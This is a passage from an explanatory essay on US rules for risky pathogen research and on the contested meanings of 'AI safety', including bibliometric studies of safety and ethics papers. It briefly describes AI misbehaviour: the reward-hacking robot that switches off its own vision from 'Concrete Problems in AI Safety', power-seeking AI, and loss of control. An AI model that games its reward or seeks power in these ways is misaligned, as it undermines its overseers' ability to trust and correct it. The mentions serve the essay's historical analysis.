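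In January 2012, flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year. This was the one measure that addressed both risks, because a virus that nobody has made can't escape, and nobody can learn from it how to make one. In *Regulating Dangerous Research*, Yandell describes new rules for work with certain pathogens, including H5N1, that the US government released the month after the halt ended.

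### A pause, then a panel

The government imposed its own pause in October 2014, this time because of accidents. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites a series of biosafety incidents at federal laboratories. But NPR's *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) reports that NIH's director, Francis Collins, explained the decision by saying the studies carried "biosafety and biosecurity risks."

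The pause covered new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS. CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research* defines this research as work that made one of these viruses more harmful or helped it spread among mammals through respiratory droplets. Officials also asked scientists without federal money to stop voluntarily, according to Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments*. Kawaoka told NPR that he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about experiments already under way. NIH, which had funded the work, was therefore helping to judge whether the pause applied to it.

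Funding resumed under a 2017 framework. If a funding agency thought a project might create a dangerous enough pathogen, it was supposed to send the proposal to a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which would weigh the risks and benefits. In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, Britschgi (2025) says the panel reviewed only "a handful" of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. He adds that it never saw the NIH-funded work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where COVID-19 first appeared. Whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic is still disputed, but either way the panel could review only the projects that agencies sent to it.

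According to *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, the framework was also limited to pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent, because officials wanted to deal with the most serious risks first. COVID-19 kills fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infects, yet it overwhelmed hospitals and economies because it spreads easily. In 2022 the biosecurity advisory board drafted a proposal to review work on pathogens with lower fatality rates too. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that the board was also considering software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

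In the same year, Boston University faced criticism over a coronavirus study. Its officials said the rules did not cover the study because it had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

### The policy that joined the two reviews

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy replaced the 2012 and 2014 policies on dual-use research and the 2017 framework with a single policy. Reviews for misuse and reviews of potential pandemic pathogens had developed separately, and the new policy would give universities one set of rules for both. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a version proposed the year before.

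Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for tighter control, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but he regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. The policy left the first decision with the funding agencies, as in 2017.

The policy caught almost no experiments because it had hardly any time to operate. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that universities had prepared plans for it to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it.

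### Executive Order 14292 and the tuberculosis grants

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" without naming any germ. A project qualifies if it could have significant consequences for society and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. Most of these outcomes match the Fink committee's categories of experiment, such as making a germ more harmful, more contagious or resistant to drugs. The order also covers making people more susceptible to an agent and recreating an extinct or eradicated one.

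The 2012 policy on misuse used nearly the same outcomes as the order, but applied them only to fifteen agents and toxins. The order dropped that list and called the broader category gain-of-function research. In 2014 that term had meant making one of a few viruses deadlier or more contagious. Under the order it could also mean making any germ resistant to a drug, which is a routine subject in bacteriology.

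NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated June 18, announced that the agency would suspend projects that met the definition, or end them if they were in certain foreign countries. NIH would allow no exceptions, and it gave scientists twelve days to review their own work. By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards, and its deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had flagged another 172 in a letter. Treatment Action Group (2025), a research and advocacy organization, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. NIH had flagged twelve of them under the outcome concerning drug resistance and detection.

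According to Treatment Action Group, most of these studies looked for the genes that help the tuberculosis bacterium resist antibiotics or evade the immune system, and some tried to weaken it. Drug resistance already exists in nature, and scientists study it to find better treatments. The group also pointed out that tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. The American Society for Microbiology protested on behalf of 40 organizations that the suspensions would make the country more vulnerable to infectious disease (ASM, 2025).

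The order and the way officials applied it were both partly to blame. NIAID first listed projects that might meet the definition, and its staff then removed those they judged didn't meet it. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH called this inappropriate and said Memoli had ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, says he added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe.

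Almost no virus research was on the list. Richard Ebright, who had counted bacteriology grants for the 2005 protest letter, told Britschgi that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the new definition. He accused the officials responsible for virology of not reporting them. If he is right, NIH in July 2025 was applying the definition more broadly than written to bacteria and much more narrowly to viruses.

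### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The order required a permanent policy within 120 days, by September 2, 2025. The government missed that deadline by more than ten months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, and officials released it eight days later.

The 2026 definition keeps the order's seven outcomes but changes the wording around them. It omits the order's opening description of research that makes an agent more harmful or more contagious, which a reader could have used to argue that a study of drug resistance alone didn't count. It also covers research with "a substantial risk" of one of the outcomes, even if the scientist isn't seeking that outcome, and it adds animals and plants to the outcome on susceptibility.

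The policy's main limit is that the research must be capable of causing substantial harm to public health, farming, the economy, national security, the environment or another critical system. Examples include an outbreak that fills hospitals and a loss of agricultural trade. This test applies whether the harm would begin with a leak, a theft or a published method, so it avoids the division between accidents and misuse that had complicated the bird flu dispute. The policy defines biosafety and biosecurity separately, in the usual American way, but a project can qualify as dangerous under either heading.

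Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. They may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could produce one of the outcomes, after a review to confirm that it doesn't meet the full definition. Suppose a microbiologist wants to study how a bacterium survives an antibiotic. If there is a substantial risk that her work will create a strain resistant to a useful drug, and such a strain could seriously damage public health, she can't get federal funding. If experts think that result is less likely but still more than a remote possibility, she can apply for review. The policy doesn't give a figure for either likelihood.

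The scientist makes the first judgment, in writing. A committee of at least five experts at her university helps her assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work within the rules. A single federal review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists answered "no," which partly addresses the kind of omission that Ebright alleged. If the work unexpectedly appears to meet the full definition, she must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

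One part of the policy applies regardless of hazard. It bars federal funding for any life sciences research in a "country of concern," or by a listed person or institution elsewhere abroad, so even a study of baker's yeast could lose its grant.

### Work on computers and work with private money

The policy prohibits purely computational research only if it involves one of the listed countries, institutions or people. A team may use software to design a new form of a virus, but the policy applies once the team proposes to make it in a laboratory. This makes sense for accidents, since a file can't infect anyone, but it is harder to justify for misuse, because somebody else could make the virus from the same file. The policy includes information hazards among the harmful consequences it describes. For now, OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and artificial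 intelligence meet.

Privately funded research is the larger gap. The 2025 order called for a strategy on research without federal money, and for proposed legislation if the government lacked the necessary powers, both within 180 days. The 2026 policy leaves the matter to a working group and acknowledges that stopping all such research would take further action by Congress. A university that receives federal life sciences money must check its privately funded projects against the definition and each year report any that meet it. The policy would therefore have required Boston University to assess its study, and perhaps report it, but would not have banned it. A company with no federal funding does not have to check or report its projects, although the government warns that ignoring the policy may affect its chances of funding later.

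### Is the definition better than a list?

Supporters of the new definition say it is based on the consequences of research instead of "a limited list of pathogens," in the words of HHS's *Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The earlier rules support their argument, because work to make a virus more contagious fell outside both the 2012 policy and the 2014 pause if neither named that virus. A definition based on outcomes also covers germs that nobody has discovered or designed yet. Supporters also argue that better containment isn't enough for some experiments. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue," according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

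Infectious disease researchers object mainly to the breadth of the restrictions and the penalties. ASM (2026) calls the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous, and argues that bans on broad categories of work would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. A scientist who can't tell which side of the line her work falls on, and whose university could lose its grants, has good reason to choose another project, and no review body would record that decision. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would prefer to spend money on facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. That would reduce accidents but do little about someone who copies a published result.

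The policy says it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products and that reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to them. This could protect much of the tuberculosis work or very little of it, depending on the reviewers. Even Lipsitch, who favors strict controls, thinks the result could range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

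The 2025 suspensions give the critics the better evidence so far. The same seven outcomes led to the suspension of tuberculosis research but apparently didn't cover much of the virus research that had prompted the controls. The 2026 policy adds independent review and audits, which might correct both errors, but it doesn't make the boundary much clearer.

### Have agencies explained how they will apply it?

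Much depends on the agencies' guidance, which the policy makes due within 180 days (by January 16, 2027) in one passage and within 120 days (by November 17, 2026) in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period. The agencies also had until October 18 to set up the federal review body.

No agency appears to have issued its guidance by mid-October, and it is unclear whether any met the November deadline. In September, more than a year after the first suspensions, NIH still listed as paused all the research it had flagged. The pause will end only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. NIH's August draft on biosafety is proceeding separately, so a university may soon need one committee to review everyday work with germs and another to decide whether an experiment is too dangerous to fund.

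## How did AI safety come to have several meanings?

The biological definitions ended up in rules that bind laboratories, but AI safety has never had a single official definition of that kind. Over about fifteen years, several groups began using the phrase for different problems, and they mostly left one another alone until governments became interested in 2023.

### Friendly AI and safety engineering

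The earliest of these groups wrote about "friendly AI." *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introductory article, defines this as an AI whose actions are on the whole good for humans and humanity, unlike the hostile machines in *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. Six weeks later, Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the theory at book length in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

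Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, proposed a different name and a different approach. He thought it was misguided to let machines make ethical decisions or to give them rights, and he wanted a new science of safety engineering for intelligent agents. He challenged scientists to build systems that could prove they were safe even while repeatedly improving themselves. He was applying engineering methods to a catastrophic risk, and people who later defined the field by either the methods or the risk often left out the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety".

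### The 2015 letter and the first grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter that thousands of people eventually signed, including prominent machine learning researchers such as Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and never uses the word "safety." CSER, a Cambridge University center whose founders had signed, announced the letter in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The announcement refers to "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" and names three people in the second group: Yudkowsky, his MIRI colleague Luke Muehlhauser, and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who wrote about superintelligence. So to the Cambridge center, at least, an AI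 safety researcher was someone who worried about very advanced AI.

Elon Musk summarized the letter as leading researchers "saying that AI safety is important" and promised $10 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. That summer the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. Bostrom received $1.5 million, roughly a fifth of that amount, for a center on policy toward superhuman AI.

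The other grants covered a wider range of problems. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist in Oregon, planned to make AI systems act cautiously in situations their designers had not foreseen. Michael Wellman would study whether trading programs could destabilize financial markets, Heather Roff would study how to keep people in control of AI weapons, and Michael Webb would study what taxes would suit a fully automated economy. The first large grant program under the name AI safety therefore paid for work on accidents, weapons and structural harms.

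But none of the project summaries is about algorithms that discriminate. The longer document (2016) that accompanied the letter had warned of a related problem, that income gaps caused by automation might fall along lines of race, class and gender. We can't tell from a list of winners whether reviewers rejected proposals on discrimination or nobody sent any.

### Accidents only

One of the grantees, Paul Christiano, then helped to write the paper that set much of the field's early technical agenda. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, limited themselves to accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design." They described five problems, using the example of a robot that cleans an office:

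- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** it switches off its own vision so that it won't find any mess.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to sort trash from lost belongings, although people can check only a few of its decisions.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out mopping methods and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** it takes habits that worked in the office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

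"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" narrowed the subject in two ways. Amodei and colleagues set aside superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could make the discussion too speculative. They also set aside privacy, fairness, security, deliberate abuse and economic effects, though they strongly supported research on all of them.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't make clear how broadly it defines the field. It notes that people often called reducing accident risk "AI safety" in public discussions, which suggests a narrow sense. Yet near the end it lists privacy, fairness and other issues under the heading "Related Problems in Safety." A researcher who studied biased lending software could have cited the paper either for or against counting her work as AI safety.

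*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the earlier paper as turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns into a technical agenda. This is partly right, since reward hacking, for example, is a general form of a problem that MIRI had already studied. But the earlier paper also gave people who had no interest in superintelligence a reason to work on AI safety.

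A later critique, Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), matched three of the problems with real cases and looked for aspects of those cases that the framework did not address. Amodei and colleagues had sorted accidents by where the technical design went wrong, which helps little when the trouble comes from the organization using the system.

### Fairness and accountability grow up separately

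According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and AI ethics both became more formal fields from the mid-2010s, as people began to use AI systems in practice. Ethics researchers concentrated on fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability and accountability, and gave particular weight to the experiences of the people affected. They had their own meetings, including the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where someone could present a paper on biased facial recognition without calling it safety research.

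The separation seems to have suited both sides. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), the technology journalist Reed Albergotti writes that for most of the previous decade only a small group used "AI safety," mainly for theoretical catastrophic risks. People who studied bias or surveillance considered their fields entirely separate.

### Three conceptions and five projects

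Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor a broad definition, the harm-reduction conception, which includes any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, whatever the size or type of harm. The catastrophic conception limits the field, entirely or mainly, to very large harms from advanced systems.

The engineering conception defines the field by its methods. Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. A project counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies such methods to AI. Many researchers think AI developers should learn from safety engineering, but the engineering conception goes further by excluding work that uses other methods.

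Some engineers complain that AI researchers have misunderstood the word "safety." *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects to treating "alignment," or steering AI toward human goals and values, as a kind of safety. Engineers distinguish between a system that meets its requirements and one that is safe, since a car may accelerate exactly as its designer intended and still kill a pedestrian.

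Here is how the three conceptions would classify five imaginary projects:

| Project | Harm-reduction | Catastrophic | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a chatbot will help someone make a dangerous virus | Yes | Yes | Yes, as hazard identification |
| Measuring how often a program misreads scans from an unfamiliar hospital | Yes | No, or only marginally | Yes |
| Arguing that an advanced AI would have reason to seek power, whatever its goals | Yes | Yes | No |
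| Finding out whether a bank's software unfairly rejects Black applicants, so that the bank can correct it | Yes | No | Only if the team uses safety engineering methods |
| Helping rejected applicants understand and challenge the bank's decision | Not necessarily | No | No |

If a funder switched from the engineering conception of AI safety to the catastrophic one, the hospital study would stop counting as AI safety and the philosophical argument would start to, although neither had changed.

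The team studying the bank could gain the AI safety label by changing its methods. A formal hazard analysis of the lending process would count as safety engineering, but interviews and a comparison of rejection rates would not obviously count.

The last project shows that even the harm-reduction conception has limits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that work to help people understand or challenge a decision isn't necessarily meant to prevent future harm. They also exclude research mainly seeking justice for people already harmed, and work on beneficial uses such as new forms of political representation. These limits depend on a project's purpose, which is easy to restate. The project would probably qualify if the team added that the applicants' challenges would help the bank find its mistakes.

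### The 2023 contest

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers and company executives signed it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the center acknowledged a broad range of urgent risks in the preamble but wrote that people found it difficult to talk about the most severe ones.

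Critics complained that such warnings from AI companies exaggerated what their products could do and drew attention away from regulating present harms. According to PBS, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that society could manage the current harms while starting to address the larger ones. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also mentions misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks. The two sides disagreed more about priorities than about which risks existed.

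In November 2023 the British government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its paper on the summit's scope, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), acknowledges that AI safety has no universally agreed definition and suggests "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI." This definition covers deliberate and accidental harms, whether physical, psychological or economic, to anyone from one person to the whole world. It is close to the harm-reduction conception.

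The summit's agenda was much narrower. It would concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and on two risks: misuse, such as help with a biological attack or cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems. British officials thought existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with misinformation, discrimination and mass automation. They also wanted a focused discussion among about 100 participants. The biologists at Asilomar had likewise put other questions aside to reach agreement on one, although the British officials explained more fully who would handle the rest.

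Some critics suspected that the word "frontier" would protect companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, calling "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that leaves existing models out of regulation. Strait made the comment in July, after four AI companies set up an industry body for frontier models.

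On November 1, the day the summit opened, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. She agreed that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons demanded global action. Then she described an elderly man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether each harm was not "existential" for the person or the family. Defining AI safety, she said, meant addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She also announced a US AI Safety Institute.

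British officials denied being worried by the competition. A Reuters report carried by RNZ (2023) quotes one government source who welcomed more voices but added, "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early."

Harris defined AI safety in terms similar to the British paper's, so the dispute was mainly about how to use the definition. The British government adopted a broad definition but then focused one meeting on a small part of it, while Harris wanted all of it to guide policy.

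The discussions at Bletchley also went beyond the agenda. The chair's statement, published by the UK government, describes misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as especially urgent, but it also records substantive discussion of AI's wider effects on society. Some critics found the summit too narrow, but John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include human rights and the UN's development goals, or "pretty much all values under the sun."

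### Did the meaning widen or narrow?

Tasioulas's complaint appears in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York. The paper argues that the meaning of AI safety has widened. It takes the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that words for harm tend to cover more over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child. The word later expanded vertically, to milder behavior such as a single or unintended act, and horizontally, to new settings such as adult workplaces and the internet.

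Fearnley and Habli start from the usual meaning in safety science, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health traditionally meant physical injury or severe psychological damage such as trauma. They then describe two changes in how people discuss AI:

- **Vertical creep:** safety now includes less severe harms. Some researchers want safety tests to measure a chatbot's effect on users' emotional wellbeing.
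- **Horizontal creep:** safety now includes new kinds of harm. Fearnley and Habli concentrate on systemic injustice, such as biased hiring, and on existential risk.

They attribute much of this to the technology, because AI can become a lonely teenager's closest companion, whereas a conventional industrial control system posed risks such as injuring a worker. They take no position on whether the expansion is good overall. It may lead developers to consider more risks and explain which harms they have addressed, but it has also contributed to conflict within the field and could make the word too vague to use.

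Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that academics and technology companies' trust and safety teams had always defined AI safety broadly in their foundational work, and that Britain had tried to restrict the term to technical issues with future advanced AI. Yudkowsky, by contrast, told him he wanted separate names for preventing AI from killing everyone and for making sure banks use it to lend fairly. He guessed that researchers on bias were broadening every term for work against extinction in order to stop that work.

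These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because each starts with a different community. To a safety engineer, discrimination and human extinction are additions to an older list of injuries and property damage. To someone who had read Yudkowsky in 2001, extinction was the original subject, and the field widened to office robots in 2016 and to fair lending only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. To a member of a trust and safety team who already dealt with fraud and harassment, a summit about frontier models narrowed the subject.

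The starting point also affects how much the York evidence proves. Existential risk was new to safety science, but it was among the first concerns of people who called themselves AI safety researchers. On this point, Fearnley and Habli describe a difference between two traditions more than a change within one, and they acknowledge in a note that their account covers both. Their case for vertical creep is stronger, since none of the early AI safety work described here was about users' moods. But they rely on selected quotations, which show that people use the word in these ways without showing how often.

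Nelson's "always" is probably too strong as well. The accident paper treated fairness as a related problem outside its scope, and many ethics researchers did not think of themselves as working on safety. Her claim is better supported for government, since the 2022 blueprint included a principle called "Safe and Effective Systems" a year before the summit.

### A word that groups share without agreeing

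In the essay *Contesting AI Safety*, the policy writer Victor Zhenyi Wang (2024) uses the blueprint and SB 1047 as his two main examples. SB 1047 was a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed shortly after the essay appeared. Wang explains that the blueprint aimed to keep risks acceptable in normal use, including the risk of discrimination. The bill dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could therefore be safe under either one and unsafe under the other.

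Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object," a sociological term for something that different groups can use together while each understands it in its own way. For example, a hiker and a geologist can plan a trip with the same map, even though the hiker is looking for paths and the geologist for rock formations.

Wang cites President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as an example of cooperation. The order covered civil rights, job losses, biosecurity and the training of powerful models by foreigners under the heading of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. A civil rights lawyer and a biosecurity expert could both support it without settling which of their concerns was about safety. This worked partly because the order could give different tasks to different agencies. SB 1047, by contrast, had to specify which models and harms it covered, so the two groups could no longer rely on a loose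 understanding of safety.

Wang also thinks a shared word can hide a conflict. Officials who want to stay ahead of China and researchers who fear extinction may both support limits on exports of advanced chips, and both may call those limits a safety measure. But rivalry with China could increase the danger of extinction, for instance by pushing both countries to build powerful systems faster. Wang argues that talk of safety obscures this trade-off, and that people should treat the term's meaning as a political question, beginning with whose safety a policy protects.

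## Which AI harms do published papers study?

Arguments over the scope of AI safety usually include claims about what its researchers work on. Several teams have checked such claims by counting papers. Their results differ widely, largely because each team first had to decide what counted as AI safety.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) questioned the common view that the field is mainly about existential risk. In November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords mentioned some form of AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe," "robust" or "align," and a word connected with a stage in a system's life, such as "design," "train" or "delete." The search found 2,666 papers, and tracing citations from 11 influential papers added 117. They then dropped papers that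 weren't mainly about AI, didn't present safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383 papers.

The reviewed papers fall into eight groups according to the risk each one addresses. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as training images with the wrong labels. The second largest covers the difficulty of monitoring systems that nobody fully understands, and the third covers mistakes in specifying what a system should do. The smallest group, undesirable behavior, includes the few papers that directly discuss existential risk.

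The review found a broad range of work, but the proportions depend heavily on how it searched. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data, so a search for that word was bound to find papers on noise. A study of biased hiring software would match only if its abstract contained one of the three word stems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people discuss much of the work on existential risk.

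*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) covers places the review omitted. It examines forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions rather than counting papers. It describes a community built on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly) and the study of existential risk. This doesn't contradict the review, because an engineer who helps image software handle bad labels could have written one of the 383 papers without having heard of this community.

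### Safety papers and ethics papers

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) added 1,397 papers by AI safety organizations and individual researchers to their original 383. They compared this set with all 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, up to July 2025. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract in random order and gave each paper up to three labels from a long list of risks.

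In the ethics set, bias in automated decisions received 843 labels. Most other harms received far fewer:

- emotional dependence on AI: 17
- job losses, wage polarization and mass unemployment: 15
- energy use and carbon emissions from AI: 14
- psychosis or suicidal thoughts triggered by AI: 5

Papers about specific catastrophes were fairly rare in the safety set, despite its reputation. Cyberattacks received 40 labels, designing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons received 21, and coups and political destabilization received 20, compared with 154 for robots and other physical systems. More abstract worries, such as an AI that seeks power or resources because they would help with almost any goal, came up more often than specific catastrophes.

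The two sets of papers also differed in their methods. Ethics researchers often involved affected people in designing systems, which safety researchers almost never did. Only the safety researchers monitored the written reasoning of AI models.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to measure how similar the abstracts were in meaning. The safety and ethics abstracts grew more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. This might mean that safety researchers are taking up new harms or, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn, that more of them write with AI tools that make everyone's abstracts sound alike.

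### Do the two groups write together?

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined who publishes with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using their own lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a trial, searching by keyword alone returned many irrelevant papers, so they had a language model check each match. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

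They then linked co-authors in a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1 percent of the links joined people in the same group, significantly more than in networks with randomly shuffled group labels.

Other results make the gap look smaller. Roytburg and Miller emphasize that the connection between the two groups depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 53 percent, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network and little from the division between safety and ethics. Chains of at most five steps connected 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, 23.6 percent of safety pairs and 15.0 percent of ethics pairs. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than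 to one another.

The keyword lists also determined who could count as linking the two groups. "Deepfakes" and "job automation" were ethics keywords, while "AI misuse" and "explainability" were safety keywords. Someone who studied deepfake scams could therefore count as an ethics researcher, even if her colleagues considered her work safety research. About half of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both lists. The figures are good evidence that the two groups mostly write separately, but weaker evidence of how far apart they are.

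### Before release and after it

Companies and universities also divide their safety research differently among topics. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They counted a paper as safety and reliability research if it contained a word such as "bias," "privacy" or "alignment" and a language model also classified it that way. They then sorted each of the 1,178 papers that met both conditions into one of eight categories.

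Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. The companies' choices of topic matter outside the companies because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for eight areas where they thought products in use posed high risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Papers on these areas made up 6 percent of university papers and 4 percent of company papers. After dividing credit for each paper among its co-authors, they counted 53 university papers and 8 company papers on misinformation. Universities had published only a little over twice as many generative AI papers overall, so their larger output alone doesn't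 explain this gap. They counted 16 university papers and 6 company papers on behavior such as persuasion, addictive design and flattery.

These totals may be too low. The search terms for medicine were "hospital," "health insurance" and "clinician," so the search could miss a paper about a chatbot that gives patients the wrong diagnosis. The totals may also be too high, because a paper can match a term without being about harm. Only 26 percent of the medical papers and 38 percent of the misinformation papers counted as safety and reliability research. The rest could be ordinary applications or studies of harm that used other words.

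Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk for the gap. They also point out that companies hold records of how people use their products that outsiders rarely see. A university team that wanted to study whether a chatbot encourages dependence might have no suitable data, however it defined safety.

A narrower definition gives far fewer company papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) counted only technical research on developing AI safely, and found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Strauss and colleagues found 383 papers with company authors, though they included two more companies and a longer period.

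### How large is the field?

The largest estimates come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO's *How we define AI safety* deliberately defines the term broadly, as research on making deployed AI systems do what they are meant to do with minimal harmful side effects. The definition includes bias, robustness and explainability but excludes most research on privacy and indirect social effects, so an article on how AI might eventually destabilize some governments wouldn't count. CSET staff labeled sample articles, and ETO then trained software to classify the rest.

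ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 AI safety articles published between 2017 and 2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Both put AI safety at about 2 percent of AI research. The latest figures are on ETO's *AI safety* page, which lists 11,829 articles from American organizations between 2019 and 2024. The page gives this as 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

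The American share was 40 percent in the first estimate and 30 percent in the second. Consecutive estimates share five of their six years, so a real change in research could hardly have caused so large a drop. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* notes improvements to the data on authors' employers, which probably explain much of the fall.

A 2026 LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, uses a narrower definition. It used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 as AI safety, with fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in separate classes. Safety's share grew from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, although one of the 2026 conferences had not yet taken place. The share over the whole period was 4.2 percent,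 about twice ETO's figure despite the narrower definition, because ETO measures safety as a share of all AI research.

The counts would treat a study of biased hiring software in different ways:

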